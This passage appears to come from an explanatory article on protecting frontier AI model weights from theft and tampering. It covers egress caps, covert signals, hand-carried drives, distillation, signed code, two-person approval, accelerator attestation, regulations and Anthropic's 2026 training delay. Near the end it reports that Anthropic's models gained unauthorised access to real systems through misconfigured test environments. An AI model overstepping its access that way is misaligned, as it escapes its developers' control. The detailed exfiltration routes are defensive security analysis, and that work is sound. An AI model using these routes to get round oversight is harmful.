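| 1,000 bits a second | 507 years | 4 minutes | A quarter of a second |

Slowing down outgoing data protects only large files. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing the weights would take longer than a human lifetime, but an encryption key, the secret number that unlocks encrypted files, would be stolen before anyone could react.

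### The egress limit in the draft SL5 standard

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave an environment in a given time. Thiergart and colleagues put one on every weight enclave, the inner zone where the weights are kept. Hardware enforces the cap, so an intruder who gains administrator rights can't raise it by changing a setting. The cap also works if nobody notices the theft, which is a big advantage over endpoint detection.

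The draft leaves the developer to calculate the cap from the model's size and how long a theft should take. If the developer of the illustrative model wants a theft to take ten years, the cap has to be about 51,000 bits a second, or 548 megabytes a day. At four bytes per token of text, that is 137 million tokens a day. If 500 researchers shared it equally, each could take out about 200,000 words a day, more than anyone could read.

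The same cap would not work for a public service. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes, twice the size of the weights. Any limit loose enough for that traffic would also allow the weights to leave in half a day. Thiergart and colleagues write that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that a developer who can't meet this condition needs other controls.

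They also suggest ways to stay under a tight cap. A system that needs a lot of data can run inside the enclave, so its traffic never crosses the boundary. Programs in the enclave can combine results before sending them, or remove a model's written reasoning and send only the answer.

### How a thief could shorten the wait

The simplest way to shorten the transfer is to make the weights smaller. The illustrative model stores each weight in 16 bits, but a thief could round each one to 4 bits and accept a somewhat worse model. The copy would then be 500 gigabytes and take two and a half years to transfer instead of ten.

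If the developer keeps copies of the weights in three enclaves, each with its own cap, a thief with access to all three could send a third of the file through each. This would cut the time needed from two and a half years to ten months. To make the theft take the full ten years, the developer would have to cut each cap to a twelfth, or about 46 megabytes a day.

The ten-month figure assumes that the thief uses every exit at full capacity and leaves no room for legitimate traffic, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who uses only a tenth of the capacity to stay hidden would need more than eight years. Monitoring therefore still matters a great deal, even though the cap is meant to work without it. The draft calls for both a cap and monitoring, including a running count of outgoing data and checks for unusual traffic patterns. The NIST control that the rule builds on also requires organisations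 to test regularly whether they can get data out.

An intruder could also hide stolen data inside permitted outputs, a technique called steganography. If the intruder can hide one bit in every ten tokens of text that leaves the enclave, sending the full checkpoint would take about 3,200 years, even using all 137 million daily tokens. A 256-bit key would need 2,560 tokens, the length of a short report.

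A state can wait years for a slow theft to finish, but a model stolen over ten years would be badly out of date. Because the weights change at every step of a training run, the thief also has to read from a single saved checkpoint throughout the theft. If staff delete that checkpoint, the thief needs a hidden copy of 500 gigabytes or more. A thief who is cut off halfway probably has little to show for it, because half a set of weights isn't usable in the way half an email archive is.

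### Egress limits at AI developers

Anthropic has published more than most about its egress limits. In May 2025, it introduced egress bandwidth controls, which it called "preliminary", along with more than 100 other security measures. Its report describes many of the other measures as established practice elsewhere and the bandwidth controls as more experimental. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights without detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised a large part of its systems.

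This aim is weaker than the SL5 draft's because it depends on someone noticing the theft. The limit slows the theft to give security systems time to detect the unusually heavy outgoing traffic and block it. How low the limit must be depends on how long detection and response take. The volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure took 19 hours to start responding to an intrusion. For the theft of the illustrative checkpoint to take longer than that, the limit must be below about 234 megabits a second. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, and for the theft to take longer than that, the limit would have to be below half a megabit a second.

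Anthropic also found that setting the limits improved its detection, because the company first had to learn how data was leaving its internal systems.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the controls as network-level restrictions that make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also lists a rule that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Without that rule, a thief might evade an egress limit by copying the weights to another account with the same cloud provider and downloading them from there.

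Anthropic still listed the limits in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten listed controls from the public version but didn't say which six. The 2025 and February 2026 descriptions don't give a rate either. Keeping such details from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how long it would take to transfer the weights out.

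Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. New computing sites come from providers whose security varies, and each site adds ways the weights could get out. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company blocks easier ways to misuse its models. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet protect weights against the most capable states.

OpenAI described a different kind of egress control in a 2024 post about its research infrastructure. Its research environment could send traffic only to approved internet addresses. This limits where data can go but not how fast, so it would not slow a thief who controlled an approved address.

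Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that early discussions had left the company sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but that by October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity. The company planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

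The prototype covered less than Anthropic had intended. The original plan, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was to simulate isolated networks at a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic reported in its October update that it did not focus on the physical security. This omission is important because people and equipment inside the building can bypass a network limit. In the same update, Anthropic added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres.

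### Covert signals

Mordechai Guri, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has spent more than a decade studying how data can leave a computer that has no network connection. Malware on the machine makes some ordinary component give off a radio signal, sound, light or heat in a pattern that carries data, and a receiver nearby picks it up. Three of his recent methods give a fair idea of the speeds involved:

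| Method | Signal | Highest rate | Greatest distance | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 2 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAMBO (2024) | Radio waves from memory chips | 1,000 bits a second | 7 metres, at lower rates | A quarter of a second | 507 years |
| SmartAttack (2025) | Ultrasound from a speaker to a smartwatch | 50 bits a second | Over 6 metres | 5 seconds | 10,000 years |
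| PIXHELL (2024) | Sound from a screen | 20 bits a second | 2 metres | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |

These results come from laboratory tests on ordinary computers. Training nodes usually have no screen or speaker, so the two methods that use sound mainly threaten staff workstations. Every node has memory that could emit a radio signal, but a hall full of running servers has much more radio noise than a laboratory.

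An attacker might try to use all 1,000 nodes at once. If each node could send 1,000 bits a second without interfering with the others, the total would be one megabit a second, and sending the checkpoint would take 185 days. This scenario is very optimistic for the attacker, because the receiver would have to separate 1,000 similar signals and stay within a few metres of every node for six months.

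Covert signals are therefore a poor way to steal weights but could work for keys and passwords. Even then, the attacker must first get malware onto the isolated machine and then get a receiver close to it. The receiver might be a hidden device or an employee's infected phone. The draft SL5 standard's shielded rooms and ban on wireless devices make the second step much harder, but shielding doesn't stop a receiver smuggled into the room from picking up the signal.

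There appears to be no public case of a real attacker stealing data from an air-gapped network with signals like these. All 17 malware frameworks that ESET reviewed used USB drives instead. This may partly reflect what investigators know how to look for, but drives are also far more practical. They can move more data over any distance, and someone is often willing to carry them.

### Drives carried out by hand

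A thief who can plug in a drive can bypass egress limits. At one gigabyte a second, copying the 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 33 minutes. If the thief leaves the building within an hour of starting, the average transfer rate is at least 4.4 gigabits a second, more than 80,000 times the rate under a cap that would make the transfer take ten years. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 2 terabytes, so searching people at the door is unlikely to be reliable.

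Preventing someone from copying the weights is easier than finding a copy afterwards. Disabling USB ports and limiting who can read the weights both help. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a system in which employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to receive temporary access. This makes theft much harder for one dishonest employee or an intruder with one stolen account. It helps less if two employees work together or if an attacker can read the storage without going through the system.

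A developer that follows the SL5 draft may regularly send whole copies of the weights from one enclave to another on encrypted drives. A thief who steals one of these drives gets 2 terabytes of unreadable data and then needs only the key to decrypt it. Malware could send out the key by any of the slow routes already described.

The main reason to take covert signals seriously is that they can leak the key to a stolen encrypted drive. A channel that would take 507 years to send the weights can send the key in a quarter of a second. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. The key has to be somewhere malware on the computer can't read it, such as a separate secure chip.

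Weights can also leave on broken drives. A cluster with petabytes of storage regularly replaces failed drives, which may still hold part of a checkpoint. Anthropic lists secure destruction of storage media among its physical controls. Encrypting everything written to the drives would make it much less serious if one left without being destroyed.

### Copying a model's answers

An egress limit has to let a model's outputs through, and a thief can use those outputs to train another model. This technique, called distillation, passes some of the original model's abilities to the new one. Thiergart and colleagues therefore include outputs among the assets to protect.

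According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copying model shows a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript has 50,000 tokens, 10,000 of them come to 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the illustrative weights. Under a cap on outgoing data that would make the weights take ten years to leave, the transcripts could leave in less than four days. The thief would then have a better model of their own, but not a copy of the original.

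Anthropic summarises its model's reasoning and paraphrases some of the text the model writes between actions, to make transcripts less useful for training other models. When it tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts, the defences clearly reduced the gains on coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. An enclave should get some of the same protection if it removes the reasoning before answers leave, as the SL5 draft suggests doing to save capacity.

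### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Research ideas are smaller still, and a rival could use them to train a comparable model without stealing anything else. In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A thief who obtained two years of such progress could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

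An egress limit does almost nothing to protect insights. The ten-page description in the first table takes four minutes to send at 1,000 bits a second, and a researcher could remember it. Insights also exist in many places, including code, documents, messages and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for attackers to get insights, compared with the 38 that RAND's earlier report listed for weights. The experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to states. An employee may also give an insight away by accident, at a conference or over dinner, which neither EDR nor an air gap can detect.

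The report's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it and few computers hold it. It sets out five insight security levels to match RAND's five levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying data and a programme to deal with insider threats, and RAND thinks developers could start on it now.

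The top two levels would change how researchers work. They may involve isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects the loss of productivity to be harder to accept than it is when protecting weights, because the rules must cover people's daily conversations as well as a set of files. Some measures may also be impossible without government help.

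A developer can reasonably choose a lower security level for its insights than for its weights. RAND gives the example of level four for weights and level two for insights. Protecting insights more strongly than weights makes less sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

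## Which protections still work when an intruder is inside?

An egress limit slows the theft of weights whether or not anyone has noticed the intruder. Some other controls also work against an undetected intruder. Developers need them because nobody can close every way in, and an intruder may need only one. *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that search caught 95% of the flaws, about 950 were left.

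### Approved and signed code

A machine can refuse to run any program that isn't on an approved list. The developer signs each approved program, because an intruder could get past a list of names by giving a harmful program an approved name. A signing tool calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Before the program starts, the machine recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

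Allowing only signed software to run stops an intruder from running new tools, even with a stolen administrator password, as long as administrators can't switch the signature check off. If the host's kernel does the checking, an intruder with code in the kernel can disable it, just as they can disable tamper protection for EDR agents. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerators in a weight enclave to check signatures themselves. An accelerator would reject firmware (the chip's built-in software) that lacked the manufacturer's signature. It would also reject unsigned versions of the small programs that carry out each calculation, even if the host instructed it to run them.

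A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the program may still be harmful. If a tampered library passes the developer's tests, it gets a valid signature and runs on all 1,000 nodes of the illustrative cluster.

An intruder may also succeed without introducing new programs. Anyone whose account can read the weights can copy them with a signed copying tool, and a flaw in a signed program may let an intruder run code in that program's memory without launching another file.

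### Two-person approval

Signed code does little against an employee who has permission to copy the weights, or an intruder who has taken over that employee's account. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to approve certain actions, especially those involving protected weights or the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, someone in the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. The developer interviews custodians and their references, intensively monitors their work on protected systems, and screens them again every 13 months.

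Approval software can enforce the rule, but an intruder who controls the server that counts approvals may be able to invent the second one. Splitting a key is stronger. In a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the developer treats the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a*, and draws the line *y* = *s* + *ax*. Each custodian gets one point on the line. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number.)

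For example, if *s* is 7 and *a* is 3, one custodian gets the point (1, 10) and another gets (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and read off the key, 7, where *x* is zero. A custodian with only the first point learns nothing about the key, because a line through (1, 10) could have any value where *x* is zero. The machine that combines the two points is still vulnerable, since it briefly holds the whole key.

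Having fewer custodians makes the rule stronger. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker. With 20 custodians, there is an 18% chance that at least one does and a 1.7% chance that at least two do. With five, the chances are 4.9% and 0.1%. But dishonest people may recruit each other, so the real chance that at least two work for an attacker is higher. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can.

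A more ordinary failure is that the second person approves requests without looking. Someone who has approved 50 routine requests this month will probably approve the next one. The developer can keep requests rare by giving most staff no way to copy the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to its weights, so staff can run the model through an interface that doesn't give them the file.

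In an emergency, one person should be able to stop a training job or disconnect a node without a second person's approval. NIST warns that waiting for two people can be dangerous when someone has to act immediately.

Nobody can approve each operation on the weights, because the training job saves a checkpoint every hour and restarts about twice a day. Instead, two people approve the job once, which gives it standing permission. An intruder who takes over one of the job's nodes inherits that permission.

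### Credentials that expire

The BRICKSTORM intruders used passwords from a vault they had opened earlier. Short-lived credentials limit this kind of attack by replacing lasting passwords with tokens that expire after, say, an hour. A program or person then has to prove its identity again to get another token. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it, compared with 45 days for a password that changes every 90 days.

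At the rate CrowdStrike reported, an AI agent can issue about 750 commands before a thirty-minute token expires. Expiry mainly protects against an intruder who saves credentials for later or tries to return after staff have cleaned the machine. An intruder who is still on the machine can collect each new token as it arrives.

The developer can also tie a credential to a secret key inside a machine's security chip, so that a copied credential doesn't work on any other machine. The intruder then has to keep operating from the compromised machine, and loses access when staff isolate it.

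The service that issues tokens becomes an obvious target, because whoever controls it can issue a token for any account. A failed renewal can also interrupt training. Hourly renewal on 1,000 nodes for 60 days means 1.44 million renewals, so even a failure rate of one in a million would cause one or two failures during the run. Nodes should therefore renew early enough to try again before the current token expires.

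### An intruder on the host tries to read the weights

Suppose an intruder fully controls one node's host, meaning its ordinary processor, memory and operating system. The host controls four accelerators. The developer has spread the trillion weights over 40 accelerators, so these four hold 200 gigabytes, or a tenth of the total.

On an unprotected node, the weights pass through the host's memory from storage to the accelerators, and the host can make an accelerator copy them back. Copying all 200 gigabytes would take eight seconds at an assumed 25 gigabytes a second. The intruder could also use the training job's permission to read the whole checkpoint from storage. All of this could look like routine checkpointing to an EDR agent.

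The SL5 draft treats the accelerator as a separate secure computer that doesn't trust its host. Each accelerator has an identity key, fixed in the chip during manufacture, and keeps its other keys where the host can't read them. As it starts, the accelerator checks its firmware and records fingerprints of what it has loaded.

The storage zone holds only an encrypted checkpoint, and a separate server keeps the decryption key. Before releasing that key, the server sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number and its recorded fingerprints with its identity key. Through this process, called attestation, a device proves cryptographically to another machine what hardware and software it is running. The random number prevents the intruder from replaying an old answer. If the fingerprints match an approved list, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this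 accelerator can decrypt.

The host then passes along a checkpoint it can't read. The accelerator closes part of its memory to the host before decrypting anything there, and encrypts any results before the host can have them. Accelerators also check one another's identity and encrypt the data they exchange. The intruder's options now look like this:

| What the intruder tries | Without these protections | With them |
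| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the checkpoint in storage | Gets all 2 terabytes | Gets encrypted data |
| Read the host's memory while the weights load | Gets this node's share | Gets encrypted data |
| Order an accelerator to copy its memory to the host | Gets 200 gigabytes from the four accelerators | The accelerator refuses |
| Tap the links between accelerators | Gets whatever passes | Gets encrypted data |
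| Run a new program on the accelerator that prints out the weights | Works | The accelerator rejects the unsigned program |
| Install altered firmware | Works if the accelerator doesn't check signatures | The accelerator rejects it |
| Stop the job or delete the checkpoint | Works | Still works |

These protections keep the weights secret but can't keep the job running. The key server may be the intruder's best remaining route to the weights. An intruder able to add an entry to its approved list could make it accept a harmful program, so changes to that list should require two people's approval.

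Attestation also can't show how a model will behave. It can prove that an accelerator is running the approved program, but a backdoored or misaligned model would produce the same proof. Thiergart and colleagues say their defences against states largely overlap with those needed against such a model, but their draft includes no measures specific to misaligned AI.

### What current accelerators leave open

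Chipmakers sell part of this design as confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from the rest of the machine while a program processes that data. Thiergart and colleagues name three ways these products fall short of SL5.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the host processor for memory isolation and for checking code. The processor has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system is not supposed to be able to read. An intruder who controls only the operating system should therefore fail to get the weights, but one who breaks the processor's protection may also defeat the accelerator's. An intruder who tampers with a library might not need to break either protection, because the training program would load the library into the protected area.

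Nvidia announced a newer platform, Vera Rubin, in January 2026, and says it extends confidential computing across a whole rack, including the processors, the accelerators and the links between them. This should make it harder to tap data moving between chips. The trusted area still includes the host processor, so the accelerator doesn't have the independence that the draft calls for.

The commercial products' security guarantees also exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD servers, including keys used for attestation. They also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine the protection of work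 on Nvidia accelerators.

An attacker with such a key may not have to enter the developer's building. If the key server accepts proof from any genuine machine, the attacker can extract a key from a server they bought and use it to forge the proof. The developer can prevent this by configuring the key server to accept only the identity keys of the developer's own 1,000 hosts and 4,000 accelerators. An attacker would then have to reach one of those machines, which is much harder in a guarded room where two people must always be present.

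The draft asks chipmakers to protect a chip's computing parts and memory against tampering, possibly by erasing the data when the chip detects an attack. It warns that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. Developers must test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, which should reveal whether the security features work as advertised. The test would probably miss a single altered chip, because a sample of 100 from 4,000 accelerators has a 2.5% chance of even including it.

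The third gap is that an intruder might combine permitted operations to leak data. Training uses many small approved programs to multiply, add, move and export numbers. A compromised host can't add programs, but it might control the order in which the approved ones run. For instance, it could run one to move weights into the space meant for results, then another to export them.

Testing the programs one at a time wouldn't find this, and testing every combination is impossible. With 200 approved programs, there are 320 billion possible sequences of five. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. The accelerator's firmware could allow only an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also doesn't require trusting the host processor. Alternatively, the developer could merge many steps into a few larger programs and verify that those can't leak data, alone or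 together. That wouldn't require the chipmaker's help but would make the software harder to write.

Both methods seem better suited to a long training run, which repeats the same steps 518,000 times, than to research on a model's internal workings, where people keep trying new calculations. The draft lists their feasibility for both kinds of work as an open question.

It is also unclear whether suitable accelerators will be available by the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Chipmakers have to design these features into the silicon before manufacture, which takes years. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will have to choose from whatever chips exist by then.

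### Finding when a run was altered

An intruder who can't steal the weights may still be able to alter them. Signed records let staff find out what changed and when. They should cover the training data, the code and settings for each part of the run, and every checkpoint.

Staff calculate a 32-byte fingerprint of each training document as it passes screening. A billion fingerprints take up 32 gigabytes. Staff combine these in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and after 30 rounds have a single fingerprint for the whole corpus, so they only need to sign that one. A node can then check any document against the signed fingerprint using 30 other fingerprints, or 960 bytes. This check will reveal whether an intruder has edited the document in storage.

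A document that was poisoned before screening passes this check, but the records can still help. The SL5 draft tells developers to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that they can scan the data again when detection improves. Similarly, when PyPI announces that a package was malicious, staff can use records of code to look up whether any node loaded it and which steps of the run it could have affected.

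Each checkpoint's record contains the checkpoint's fingerprint and the fingerprint of the previous record. An intruder who changes an old record therefore has to change all the later ones, and staff can detect this by comparing the latest fingerprint with a copy kept elsewhere. The fingerprint is only 64 characters long, so they could keep the copy on paper.

The signed records stop an intruder from secretly replacing a checkpoint in storage, because the job can check its fingerprint before restarting. They fail if the intruder controls the nodes that write the checkpoint, since those nodes will produce a valid record of altered weights. Accelerators that run only approved code and sign their own results would make this attack much harder.

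Suppose a tampered library starts altering every training step on day 20, and staff discover it on day 50. If they can't determine when the tampering began, they have to restart from the beginning and lose the first 20 days of good work as well, which is 480,000 machine-hours.

If the team has saved two checkpoints each day, taken an hour apart, and kept them out of the intruder's reach, it can quickly find the day the tampering began. The team starts with a pair from about day 25, repeats that hour of training on clean machines, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. A mismatch means the tampering had already begun, so the team next tries a pair from about day 12. Each test halves the range, and six tests are enough for 50 days. The tests use about 6,000 machine-hours, and the checkpoints take up 200 terabytes.

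This search works only if the tampering continued after it began. If an intruder altered a single step on day 20, all the other hours would look correct, so staff might have to repeat the whole run to find the change.

### What rules and developers' frameworks require

Public rules include some of these controls but are much less strict than the SL5 draft. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply.

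The code's security measures include endpoint or intrusion detection on networks and devices, with a security team to follow up on alerts. They also include restricted physical access, and sandboxing to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to an outside system, but they do not include an air gap.

The code is more specific about controls inside the boundary. Under the code, developers should keep a register of the devices that hold unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit access to the people and software that need it. They should also check training data for tampering and use confidential computing where appropriate. Developers can substitute other measures that meet the same objectives, so two signatories may have quite different protections.

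California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. The law lets developers choose which controls to use.

Developers' frameworks tie security to what a model can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. Thiergart and colleagues recommend SL5 for a developer approaching that point. RAND's SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of its SL4 attacker. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models with "High" capability. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

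Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, is the third new version to take effect in ten weeks. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new threats, but outsiders have to check a commitment's current wording before relying on it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring from prevention. Its monitoring includes automated reviews of model actions after they happen. Its "blocking interventions" include model weight security, sandboxing during training and evaluation, and reviews of proposed code changes. These interventions are closer to the controls in the SL5 draft because they can stop an action before anyone has to respond to an alert.

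These controls matter for AI agents as well as human intruders. When Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, the company attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. Limiting what the models could do with that access would have helped even after the isolation failed.

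### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic is replacing third-party parts of its software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. This should reduce the risk from attacks like the one on LiteLLM. But the new code will have bugs, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them. The SL5 draft reserves this approach for critical components whose suppliers pose an unacceptable risk.

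Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. Six weeks is long enough to replace long-lived passwords, remove unnecessary permissions and fix many bugs, but far too short to build new security features into an accelerator.

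The delay is narrower than some headlines suggest. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its defences against misuse. It also limited internal use of one model while it did further testing and worked on monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Of these measures, restricting internal use is the closest to a control inside the boundary, because it reduces what a misbehaving model can reach.

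Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the company to judge its own work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might fall in a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's earlier schedule to know. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

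*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would take some of these decisions away from developers. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He also calls for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. They can check claims that outsiders can't, but they are also more insiders, so their accounts need the same limits as everyone else's.

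Deutscher reports that Amodei also wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test the protection of weights. Such a test should include a phase like CISA's "assume breach" exercise at the water utility. The auditors could start with full control of one host, try to read the weights from its accelerators and alter a checkpoint, and see whether any technical protection stopped them before a person did.
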